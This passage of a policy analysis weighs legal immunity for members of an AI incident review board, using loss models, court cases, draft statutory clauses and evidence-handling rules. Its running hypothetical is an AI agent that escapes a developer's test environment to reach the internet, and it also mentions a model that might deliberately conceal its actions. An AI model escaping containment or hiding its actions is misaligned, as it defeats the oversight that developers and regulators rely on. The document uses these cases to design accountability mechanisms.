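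| Rule | Chance of suit | Defense cost to member | Chance of losing × damages | Expected loss | What the rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 10% | $500,000 | 20% × $1 million = $200,000 | $70,000 | Nothing |
| Good faith, decided at trial | 10% | $500,000 | 2% × $1 million = $20,000 | $52,000 | Chance of losing |
| Good faith, decided early, costs paid | 5% | $5,000 in lost time | 2% × $1 million = $20,000 | $1,250 | Also the defense cost and the chance of suit |
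| Absolute protection | 1% | $50,000 | $0 | $500 | Removes damages; makes suits rare and short |

Good-faith protection decided at trial makes the member a tenth as likely to lose the suit, but it reduces the expected loss by only about a quarter, because most of that loss is legal fees. An early decision, with the member's legal fees paid, removes nearly all of the expected loss. It also makes a suit less likely, because a developer that mainly wants to punish the member can no longer do so cheaply.

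Suppose vaguer wording would make a suit a tenth as likely. Softening the report would then save the member an expected $46,800 if good faith is decided at trial, but only $1,125 if a judge decides it early and someone else pays. A member willing to give up $5,000 to tell the plain truth would soften the report under the first rule but not under the second.

The results are very different for a member who knew that the finding was false. If the manager has some evidence of this, the judge will not dismiss the case early and the indemnity probably won't apply. With a 10 percent chance of suit, $500,000 in costs and an even chance of losing $1 million, the expected loss is $100,000, compared with $500 under absolute protection. Replacing the early good-faith rule with absolute protection would save the honest member $750 and the dishonest one $99,500.

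Supporters of absolute protection would object, with some reason, that judges cannot reliably tell the two apart at an early stage. If one in five cases that should end early went to trial instead, and nobody else paid the member's costs, the average defense would cost $140,000 and the honest member's expected loss would be $8,000. Softening the report would then save the member $7,200, enough to change the member's mind. The case for qualified protection therefore depends heavily on early decisions and on someone else paying the member's costs, and current good-faith rules often provide neither.

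### Whether fear of suits softens findings

The best direct evidence comes from newspapers. In 1986, Renas, Hartmann and Walker asked the managing editors of American dailies how willing they would be to publish four items, including an editorial accusing a police chief of lying to the city council (*An Empirical Analysis of the Chilling Effect*). Depending on the item, 23 to 34 percent became less willing to publish when they imagined that an official had to prove only negligence instead of actual malice. That rose to 36 to 50 percent when they imagined that a newspaper could be liable even if it had been careful.

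Newspapers that had been sued but had never paid damages were more sensitive to the change than newspapers that had never been sued. This fits the model, in which legal fees matter more than awards. However, Renas and colleagues found no sign that insurance made editors bolder, which counts against the view that paying members' costs will solve the problem. More than 90 percent of the newspapers had insurance, which left few uninsured ones for comparison, and cautious newspapers may have been more likely to buy it. Only 12 percent of the editors sent usable answers, and they were predicting their own behavior.

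Credit rating agencies, which grade companies' debt, provide evidence of actual behavior. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act made it easier to sue or penalize them over inaccurate ratings. The people likely to sue were investors who had trusted overly generous ratings. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, by Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, found that the agencies became harsher. The odds that a corporate bond was rated speculative ("junk") rose by 19 percent. The odds of a false warning, meaning a junk rating on a bond that did not default within a year, rose by 84 percent. Investors seem to have noticed, because the average fall in a company's share price after a downgrade shrank from about 2.5 percent to 1.2 percent.

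The rating agencies had shifted their ratings in the direction less likely to get them sued. Developers and managers sue over findings that are too harsh, so the same pressure would make an AI review board too lenient. The comparison is imperfect because rating agencies are large companies and the act increased their regulatory penalties as well as their exposure to lawsuits.

The main evidence on the other side comes from the UK Supreme Court's *Jones v Kaney* (2011). A motorcyclist hit by a drunk driver had hired a psychologist as his expert witness. He alleged that she had signed a joint statement that called him deceitful and did not reflect her views, and that he had to settle for much less as a result. The court let him sue her for negligence, ending expert witnesses' immunity from such claims by their own clients. Lord Phillips noted that neither party had empirical evidence on whether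 the immunity made experts more candid. Barristers had lost a similar immunity about ten years earlier, and he had seen no decline in their readiness to do their duty to the court. In a survey, 92 of 106 experts said they would keep working if their immunity were substantially reduced, though he gave this little weight.

*Jones* allowed clients to sue their own expert witnesses for negligence, but the UK Supreme Court kept the experts' absolute privilege against defamation claims. The case is therefore weak support for letting people sue board members who criticize them. A negligence claim is also harder to bring, because the client needs a second expert to show that the first was negligent, whereas a criticized manager can allege malice without one.

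Nobody appears to have compared the reports of incident review boards whose members had different levels of protection. Research on other officials is also thin. *Defensive Administration*, an Italian study of officials who avoid decisions for fear of liability, describes the problem as much discussed but hard to detect, and looks for it in the market for officials' insurance and the timing of public works contracts. *The public management of liability risks* (Halliday, Ilan and Scott, 2011) notes that people still worry about liability undermining public policy, even though claims of a "compensation culture" are somewhat inflated. It is reasonable to think that fear of lawsuits softens findings, but there is no good estimate of how much. For AI boards, researchers could compare drafts with final reports, or ask experts who declined to serve why they declined.

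### Lies, carelessness and technical errors

The simplest argument for qualified protection is that the law should not encourage members to publish accusations they know are false. A suit may also be the victim's only realistic remedy, which is why the US Supreme Court refuses most officials absolute immunity from constitutional claims. Judge Learned Hand defended absolute immunity in *Gregoire v. Biddle* (1949) on grounds much like those for judges' immunity. Exposing guilty officials to suits also puts innocent ones on trial, which he feared would discourage "all but the most resolute, or the most irresponsible". His argument is more persuasive for prosecutors, who make enemies every week, than for a board that publishes two or three reports a year. Such a board would attract few suits, and a government could afford to defend them.

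Immunity might also make members less careful. In *Jones*, Lord Brown hoped that the risk of being sued would stop experts from overstating their clients' cases at the outset. Norton (2018), in *Is “Defensive Practice” Defensible?*, describes the view that liability makes public officials more prudent. Rating agencies provide some evidence for this. According to *The Effect of Changes in Legal Liability on Credit Rating Agencies’ Reliance* (2022), after Dodd-Frank they waited for more quarters of good financial results before raising a company's rating.

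But an upgrade is the kind of rating that can get an agency sued. Board members would likewise have most reason to double-check their harshest findings, and less reason to check whether they had been too lenient. If members lose protection only for bad faith, they are still not liable for carelessness. Anyone who wants lawsuits to make members more careful would have to support liability for negligence and accept more suits against honest people.

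The effect of immunity on public trust is harder to judge. People may resent a board that can ruin a career without answering for it in court. But the NTSB's members have strong protection as federal employees, and the board's reports are widely respected. Wheeler (2024), in *Written Testimony for The Cyber Safety Review Board*, credits much of the NTSB's success to its practice of publishing the facts and then its analysis. Readers can see that practice in the reports, while few are likely to know whether they could sue the members.

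That practice is harder to copy in AI. A board might rerun a model and conclude that it deliberately conceals its actions, when the real cause is an odd feature of the board's test. Outsiders without access to the model could not discover the error. Supporters of qualified protection can argue that a lawsuit would at least force the board to explain itself. But the judge would need the same model, logs and specialist help, and qualified protection would still cover an honest member whose finding was wrong.

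The threat of a lawsuit might make a board's findings worse. *The wrong kind of information* (Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider, 2023) models mathematically a court that can verify only some of the information behind a decision. The court uses that part to judge whether the decision-maker was biased, which discourages decision-makers from acting on the rest. In a suit over an AI incident review, a judge could verify that a manager's account opened an alert, but could not easily verify a specialist's sense, from years of work with similar models, that an agent's explanation was false. A board member who feared a suit might leave out that opinion even if it was well founded. Giving independent experts access to the AI model would be a more direct way to catch errors than a lawsuit.

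### Conflicts of interest

Members may work for a rival of the company under review, or own its shares. At the January 2024 hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, Tarah Wheeler pointed out that all 15 members of the Cyber Safety Review Board had other jobs. She added in her written testimony that those jobs were their main sources of income and influence. She admired several members personally and blamed how the government had set up the board.

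The technology companies John Miller represented disagreed about whether employees of security firms should be members. Some thought their knowledge of current threats would be valuable, while others feared that competitors would be biased or look biased. Miller doubted that keeping industry members out of subpoena votes would remove the appearance of a conflict. Trey Herr observed that officials can have conflicts too, since someone in government may have approved or bought the system that failed.

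*Reenstierna* illustrates the danger that a member will abuse the position, and absolute protection would remove one penalty for doing so. Supporters of absolute protection can reply that conflict rules can prevent the harm, whereas a lawsuit comes years later and requires proof of a bad motive. Wheeler told the senators that recusal was the bare minimum for members who could profit from an investigation of a competitor. U.S. Senator Warner's bill would go further by requiring members of its AI board to publicly disclose relevant financial and employment relationships, report even the appearance of a conflict, and leave the board if they break its conflict policy.

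Strict conflict-of-interest rules are harder to apply in frontier AI because so many of the people who understand the models work or have worked for developers. The 22 members the Department of Homeland Security chose for an AI advisory board in April 2024 included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, according to CryptoSlate's *US government appoints Sam Altman, other tech execs*. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* warns that there is no real enforcement if the only people able to audit AI systems work for the regulated companies. Warner's bill includes some of these people on its board despite this problem.

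Members without such ties may acquire them later. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a worry about "composition drift" on the body that regulates American brokers, where the interests of members meant to represent the public can change over time. An academic on an AI board might have a reason to be lenient because they hope for a job at the company under review or need its models for research. No one can sue for defamation over a finding that is too lenient, so qualified protection discourages bias only when it is against the developer.

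Deterring experts also does more harm when they are scarce. Before English experts lost their immunity, a judge warned that courts in child care cases needed more medical experts than were available, so even small disincentives mattered. The court in *Jones* did not think losing the immunity would deter many experts, since professionals routinely insure themselves against such claims. AI researchers on a new kind of board might find that insurance harder to buy.

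### Secret evidence, share prices and disputed causes

Some of a board's evidence may be secret. Warner's bill would have members obtain Top Secret clearances and let them meet in private to discuss classified or proprietary information. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that the results of examining a frontier model could be important to national security. As with confidential logs, a member accused of bad faith might be unable to show secret evidence to a court. This is a good argument for absolute protection, but secrecy also makes a dishonest member harder to detect.

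Wheeler would keep all classified information from the board, because readers cannot properly judge an analysis that leaves facts out. That would also avoid the legal problem. At the hearing, however, Senator Richard Blumenthal questioned whether a board could do without such information when national defense was involved, as it would be in an AI breach by a foreign government.

A finding could also move share prices. If a board's report had the same effect as the average credit downgrade before Dodd-Frank, it would take about $25 billion off the value of a company worth $1 trillion. There is no evidence on whether AI findings would have effects that large, but even a much smaller fall would give the company a reason to sue for an enormous sum. With damages of $100 million instead of $1 million, a member's expected loss under the early good-faith rule rises from $1,250 to about $100,000.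 For a member with only $2 million, who cannot lose more than that, the expected loss is $2,250. But that member would still face a small chance of losing everything, and many people would refuse to serve on those terms. Very large damages are probably the strongest remaining argument for absolute protection, although a cap on damages would answer much of it.

Finally, experts may honestly disagree about why an agent acted as it did. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, a board would have had to decide how to divide the blame among the models' training, the test design and the managers who let the tests resume. If three members blamed a manager and two did not, the manager's lawyer could present the minority's emails as proof that the majority knew the finding was false. The members could reduce this risk by publishing their disagreement in the report. The manager could then show the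 dissent to a future employer, and the emails would reveal little that was not already public.

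## A protection clause for an AI incident review board

The drafter of a statute for an AI review board must decide whom to protect, for which acts and against which claims. The drafter must also decide what defeats the protection, who rules on that question and when, who pays the lawyers, whether litigants can use the board's report, and how people blamed in the report can correct it. A hypothetical case can test the possible answers.

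In a hypothetical case, an agent escapes from a developer's test environment and reaches the internet. Senator Markey's proposed board would investigate this kind of incident, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. A US federal board reports that the developer ignored two alerts and that its head of safety misled investigators about when the company learned of the escape. The finding about the alerts turns out to be wrong, because engineers had answered both in a second logging system that the board never saw. The head of safety still disputes the other finding.

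Four people contributed to the report. A full-time federal member voted for it. An unpaid academic wrote the passage on the alerts and honestly believed it. An engineer from a rival laboratory also voted for the report and had earlier leaked the draft to a reporter. An auditor whom the developer paid to analyze the logs explained the results to the board but had checked only one of the two systems.

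### Whom and what the clause covers

Section 74 of Australia's Cyber Security Act (Australian Government, 2024) has a useful list of people to protect: the chair, other members, outside experts, staff, consultants and witnesses. It applies to anyone who "is or has been" one of these, so a member who leaves the board keeps the protection for earlier work. An American drafter should add the employees of any firm the board hires, to avoid the gap in the FRONTIER Act, which names an organization but leaves out its staff.

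It is harder to decide how much to protect the auditor. If the clause protected all of the auditor's work, the developer could not claim compensation for a careless audit it had paid for. With no protection, the auditor would have a reason to tell the board as little as possible. A sensible compromise is to protect what the auditor tells the board, as for any other witness, and leave the auditor's contract with the developer enforceable. But the developer should not be able to use a confidentiality term to punish the auditor for answering the board's questions.

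Members need strong protection for their deliberations, because they have to try out accusations that they may later drop. The official report needs the same protection, and so does an accurate press summary that the board has approved. Interviews are riskier, because a speaker can add an accusation that nobody has checked. Good-faith protection is enough for interviews the board has authorized. Leaks to reporters or competitors should have no protection, but a member who thinks the board is hiding a danger should be free to tell an inspector general or a committee of Congress.

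The Australian act also deals with leaks by people who receive a draft for comment. They may use the draft to prepare a response, but most other uses can lead to a civil penalty of up to 60 penalty units, roughly A$20,000 for an individual. Even the higher maximum for companies would hardly deter a frontier developer.

### Claims, bad faith and legal costs

Section 74 bars only suits for damages, so a court can still review how the board behaved. This limit is worth copying because the head of safety may have no other way to challenge a finding.

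The clause should describe the harm it covers as well as the legal claims. If it barred only defamation suits, a developer might claim the same losses by alleging that members broke its terms of access, as X did against the Center for Countering Digital Hate. State legislatures cannot take away federal claims, so members of a New York board could still be sued under the federal trade secrets statute.

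If "good faith" is the only test, a claimant will look for bad motives in the members' emails. A drafter could instead define bad faith as conduct that is easier to prove than motive. A member would lose protection for publishing a finding they seriously doubted or knew to be false, for concealing a financial interest in the review, or for knowingly breaking a rule on confidential material. A member who disliked the developer but did none of these things would still be protected.

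Under the Australian act, a member who relies on section 74 has an "evidential burden". The member must point to evidence that suggests a reasonable possibility of good faith, and the claimant then presumably has to disprove good faith. The board's records might be enough, but the member would probably need a lawyer to present them. Putting the whole burden on the claimant, as the British clause for the Financial Conduct Authority does, protects members better.

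A judge should decide whether the claimant has specific evidence of bad faith before allowing discovery, and either side should be able to appeal that decision immediately. The government should pay the member's lawyer as the bills arrive and recover the money from the member only if a court finds bad faith. In the United States, the statute itself needs to authorize these payments.

### The report in court and the right to answer

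If Congress copies the NTSB's evidence bar, it should say expressly that the bar does not apply to suits over the report itself.

Australia also protects the time of the people who wrote the report. Under section 75, the chair can certify that a person took part in a review. That person then need not comply with a subpoena to answer questions about it in most courts, and nobody can compel them to give an expert opinion. A member who is sued could still choose to testify. But if the head of safety accused one member of lying, the other members might be able to use their certificates to avoid saying what they heard. An AI statute should let a judge lift a certificate once a claim of bad faith has survived the early ruling.

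The Australian board also may not identify an individual in its final report without that person's consent. In the invented case, leaving out the name would not hide who had misled the investigators, because a developer usually has only one head of safety. The board would have to drop the finding or put it somewhere other than the report. It could send suspected lies to prosecutors, who can test them in court, and report publicly only that some evidence was unreliable. The Australian act lets the board disclose information for prosecutions over false statements. However, the public would learn less, and a prosecutor might never act.

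A Lawfare commentary makes a related objection to Australia's ban on apportioning blame. It argues that the ban makes it harder for the board to say that a company's poor decisions may have led to a serious incident, as the US board said of Microsoft. The act does let the board publish facts from which readers may infer blame, so a report could probably say that nobody answered the alerts, but not that the developer was at fault.

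Protecting board members leaves the people discussed in a report with fewer remedies, so the statute should give those people a right to respond. They should receive six weeks' notice of any criticism, along with the logs that support it. Australia's board must consider responses to a draft report, but it can choose which affected companies and people receive the draft. After publication, an independent reviewer should rule on requests for correction within a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, and the board should print any correction at the top of the original report.

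In the invented case, six weeks might have been long enough for the developer to find the second logging system. If it wasn't, the reviewer could still correct the finding. Members' immunity should not depend on whether they followed this procedure perfectly, because a claimant could then start a damages suit by alleging a defective notice. A court can instead order the board to follow the procedure.

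### Court-level protection for a board that decides penalties

A board with the power to fine developers could have the immunity of a court if it also had a court's procedures.

> *This clause is the author's illustration.* (1) When conducting a hearing or deciding on a penalty under this Act, a member has the same immunity as a judge of a United States district court. A witness at such a hearing has the same immunity as a witness in that court. (2) The board may not penalize a person, or find that a person acted dishonestly, until that person has seen the evidence and had a hearing before members who took no part in the investigation. (3) That person may appeal to a court on the facts and the law. (4) A breach of subsection (2) is a ground of appeal and does not affect a member's immunity.

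This package gives people the board blames the best chance of clearing their names. The developer could question the auditor about the missing logs at the hearing, and an appeal court could overturn the finding even if the board had acted fairly. Board members could decide against a rich company without worrying about their savings.

The main weakness is that a board that punishes companies will have trouble getting candid information from them. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) examined nine safety-critical industries, including aviation and nuclear power. They note that reporting systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability, because companies that expect a fine are reluctant to report. They suggest that governments may need a separate system for each goal. They studied reporting systems, but an engineer whose interview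 could lead to a fine has the same reason to say little.

Federal fines also raise a constitutional problem. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud, the accused has a right to a jury trial. A developer facing a large fine from an AI board would probably claim the same right. A board that could only suspend a license might avoid the problem.

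### Absolute privilege for the report, good faith for everything else

The second package suits a board that investigates but does not impose penalties. It resembles the British rules for statutory inquiries, with weaker protection for what members do outside the report.

> *This clause is the author's illustration.* (1) No current or former member, employee or expert of the board is liable for harm to reputation, or for business lost as a result, caused by a report or summary that the board approved and published under this Act, even if the person acted in bad faith. (2) These persons, and witnesses who give the board information, are not liable in damages for any other act done in good faith for the purposes of a review. (3) This section does not protect a disclosure made to a reporter or competitor without the board's authorization.

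A lawsuit would most likely be over the report itself, and a judge could dismiss such a suit without asking what anyone believed. This would especially help outside experts in the United States who may not count as federal employees. Members would still have to act honestly when handling evidence or giving interviews.

But the package also protects a member who deliberately puts a lie in the official report. If the engineer had invented evidence against the head of safety to hurt a rival, the head of safety could not recover damages from the engineer. The other board members have to approve the report and might catch the lie, but they would often depend on the engineer's technical judgment. The package therefore needs strict recusal rules and real penalties for misconduct.

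### Good-faith protection with early dismissal and paid costs

The third package keeps a claim open against a dishonest member and tries to make the process cheap for an honest one.

> *Author's illustration.* (1) No current or former member, employee, expert or witness is liable in damages for an act done for the purposes of a review unless the claimant proves bad faith. (2) Bad faith means publishing a finding while knowing it was false or seriously doubting it, knowingly giving the board false information, concealing a financial interest in the review, or knowingly breaking the board's rules on confidential material. (3) The complaint must set out specific facts that would prove bad faith. The court must decide within 90 days whether it does, and may not allow discovery before it rules. Either side may appeal the ruling immediately. (4) The government must pay the defendant's legal costs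 as they fall due, and may recover them only if a court finds bad faith.

Based on the earlier model's figures, early rulings and payment of legal costs give an honest member most of the benefit of absolute protection, but the head of safety could still sue a member who had lied. A legislature that is uncomfortable protecting deliberate falsehoods should prefer this combination to absolute protection.

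The clause depends on judges making good decisions with little evidence. A careful liar who left no messages would probably escape liability, since the claimant could not use discovery to look for proof. An honest member who wrote "I'm not sure about this" in an early draft might have to go through a trial. The clause should say that doubts do not prove bad faith if the member later resolved them or the report discloses them.

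The Westfall Act complicates the last two packages for a federal board because its protection does not depend on good faith. If Congress treated outside members as employees for tort claims, as the 2023 DHS draft did, the good-faith test would rarely matter in a defamation suit. Leaving them outside the Act would give an academic member less protection than a full-time colleague who voted for the same finding. Congress could reduce this difference by covering all members and letting anyone harmed by a proven lie recover a capped sum from the government.

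### The invented case under each package

The table assumes that the academic and the engineer are not federal employees for tort purposes, and that every package includes the right to answer.

| Person or finding | Court-level protection | Absolute privilege for the report | Good faith with early dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time member, for voting | Immune | United States becomes the defendant and owes nothing for defamation | Same, even if the member was dishonest |
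| Academic, for the mistaken passage | Immune | Not liable | Not liable, because the mistake was honest; government pays the lawyer |
| Rival's engineer, for voting | Immune, but the conflict could overturn the decision | Not liable, even for a deliberate lie | Suit continues only with specific evidence of bad faith |
| Rival's engineer, for the leak | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected; may have to repay legal costs |
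| Auditor, for information given to the board | Immune if given as testimony at a hearing | Protected if given in good faith | Protected unless the auditor knew it was false |
| Auditor, for careless work under the contract | Developer can sue | Developer can sue | Developer can sue |
| Mistaken finding about the alerts | Court can overturn it | Independent reviewer can correct it | Independent reviewer can correct it |
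| Head of safety, if the accusation is false | Appeal, but no damages | Correction, but no damages | Correction, and damages from an outside member who lied |

If the developer counted as a public figure, the academic would probably win even without a clause, because the developer could not prove actual malice. The clause would mainly save the academic time and legal fees. No reasonable package of protections would cover the engineer's leak, but the developer would still have to prove who gave the draft to the reporter, which may be difficult if the reporter refuses to say. The board could make this easier by giving each member a slightly different copy of the draft.

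Under any of the packages, the developer could sue the auditor for carelessly checking only one system. But if the developer had never told the auditor about the second system, a judge could reduce or reject the claim because the developer would share the blame.

### Financial interests and recusal

The engineer should not have worked on this review. To address such conflicts, the Australian Government's *Cyber Security (Cyber Incident Review Board) Rules 2025* (2025) require candidates to disclose their relevant interests, financial or otherwise, to the minister before appointment. Members must disclose any interest in a particular review to the board, which records it in its minutes. They may not take other paid work that the minister thinks could conflict with their duties, and the minister can dismiss a member who fails to disclose an interest without a reasonable excuse.

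A member with an interest must normally stay out of the discussion and the vote, but the other members can decide, after that member leaves the room, to let them take part. This exception could matter a lot on a board drawn from industry. According to The Record's *Australia launches cyber review board*, the chair is a senior security executive at Telstra, and other members come from companies such as Boeing Australia and the logistics company Toll. If the board reviewed an attack on Optus, Telstra's main competitor, the chair would presumably have to disclose that interest, but the other members could still let the chair take part.

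An AI statute should not allow that exception for employees of a direct competitor. They could answer technical questions as witnesses without seeing the board's draft. Under the DHS draft's recusal rule, a competitor's employee might argue that their employer had no financial interest in the outcome. Naming competitors in the rule would prevent that argument. Full-time members, which Egan and Nie recommend for their AI board, would have no outside employer but could still own shares.

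The disclosure form should also ask about interests common in AI research, such as stock options in private companies, free computing credits, research grants, special access to unreleased models and current job negotiations. The disclosure rule in Senator Warner's bill might not cover free access to a model.

### Weights, logs and classified annexes

The best way to keep members from losing model weights is not to give them copies. The U.S. Senate text of the Warner bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. It would set up a secure test-bed where qualified independent experts could examine models. The agency could restrict what those experts published only as much as necessary to protect classified or proprietary information. A review board could rerun an incident in that test-bed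 and leave with the results but not the weights.

The bill's access requirement is tied to a model's release, so it might not cover an internal model that escaped during testing. GovAI recommends that reporting rules cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The board's right of access should cover the same incidents.

If a board does store weights, the "moderate impact" security standard in the DHS draft looks too low. That standard is meant for systems whose breach could cause serious harm, but the theft of a dangerous model might cause severe or catastrophic harm, which the federal "high impact" category covers. The board should also record who opens each file, require two people to approve any export, and ban copies on personal devices. Clear rules like these protect careful members and help a developer show that someone broke one.

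Logs need similar care because they can contain users' conversations, passwords and working exploits. They must also be kept long enough for the board to read them. The preservation rules that GovAI proposes would help, as would the better agent attribution it calls for, which means tracing an action to the agent responsible. The DHS draft would have let the board use an existing law that requires communications and cloud companies to preserve records for 90 days on request, renewable once for another 90 days. An AI statute should apply such a duty directly to developers and start it automatically when they discover a serious incident.

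Some evidence will be too sensitive to publish. Australia's board puts what it redacts in a separate "protected" report, with its reasons for each redaction, and sends it to the minister and the prime minister. The minister can share the protected report only for listed government purposes. An AI board could do the same, but it should not use the protected report to make accusations that nobody can answer. If the evidence against a company's head of safety were classified, a lawyer with a security clearance should be able to see it and challenge it on that person's behalf.

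Clearances can also threaten a board's independence. Under the Warner bill, a member must leave the board if they are denied a clearance or if the commerce secretary restricts their access to classified information. An administration could use either rule to remove someone it disliked. In Australia, members must be eligible for at least a secret-level clearance, and the terms of reference for a particular review can require a higher level. A member without the higher clearance can miss that review and stay on the board. An American statute could adopt this approach and let an independent official hear appeals from members who lose their access.

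### Confidence in findings about causes

The DHS draft and the Australian act both require findings, but neither requires the board to say how sure it is of them. American intelligence agencies have a useful rule that their analysts must state how likely something is separately from how confident they are in the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate.

In the invented case, the board could have written that the developer probably ignored the alerts, and added in a separate sentence that its confidence was low because it had seen only one logging system. The developer would then have known what to look for. For a finding about why the agent escaped, the board should also say how many times it reran the model, in what share of runs the agent escaped, and any differences between the test and original conditions.

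Stating uncertainty can also reduce legal risk. In defamation cases, English judges distinguish between saying that someone is guilty, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect them, and that there are only grounds to investigate. A member defending a weaker statement has less to prove. But a board cannot make an accusation safe by adding "possibly", because readers may still take it as an accusation. If the evidence about the head of safety is too weak to support any of these statements, the board should leave the accusation out.

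### Joint reviews

OpenAI's breach of the Services Australia portal involved an American developer and an Australian victim, so a full review would need evidence from both countries. The existing texts make little provision for sharing evidence between countries. The Australian act lists the purposes for which its board can disclose material from companies, and helping a foreign board is not one of them. The board might argue that sharing evidence was part of its own review, but an explicit power would be safer. The DHS draft provided for sharing voluntary submissions with US federal agencies but did not mention foreign ones.

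Australia could already bring an American investigator into a review by appointing them to the board's Expert Panel. The rules accept foreign security clearances that Australia recognizes as equivalent. Once appointed, the investigator would have the good-faith immunity in section 74 and could receive a certificate against subpoenas. But in an American court, they would have to rely on American law, including the Westfall Act if a federal agency had assigned them to the review.

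Aviation has a more complete system. Under Annex 13, the country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation. Other countries connected to the aircraft, such as the one where it was designed, can send representatives, who may examine evidence and suggest questions. The representatives must not reveal the investigation's progress or findings without the lead country's consent. Their countries normally have 60 days to comment on the draft report, and the lead country must either amend the report or, if the commenting country wishes, attach its comments.

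For AI, having the developer's home country lead would often be more practical, because that country can compel the developer to produce the model and its logs. But it may also want to protect a valuable company. The victim's country should therefore have full access to the evidence, subject to security rules, and a right to publish its disagreement with the report.

The countries would also need to agree on legal protection before they began. Each should protect visiting members as it does its own, and jointly approved reports as it does those of its national board. They should agree on evidence rules too, because a report that litigants cannot use in an American damages suit might still be admissible in England. The lead board should handle notices of criticism for all of them, so that the head of safety answers the accusation only once. Every participating board should publish any later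 correction.
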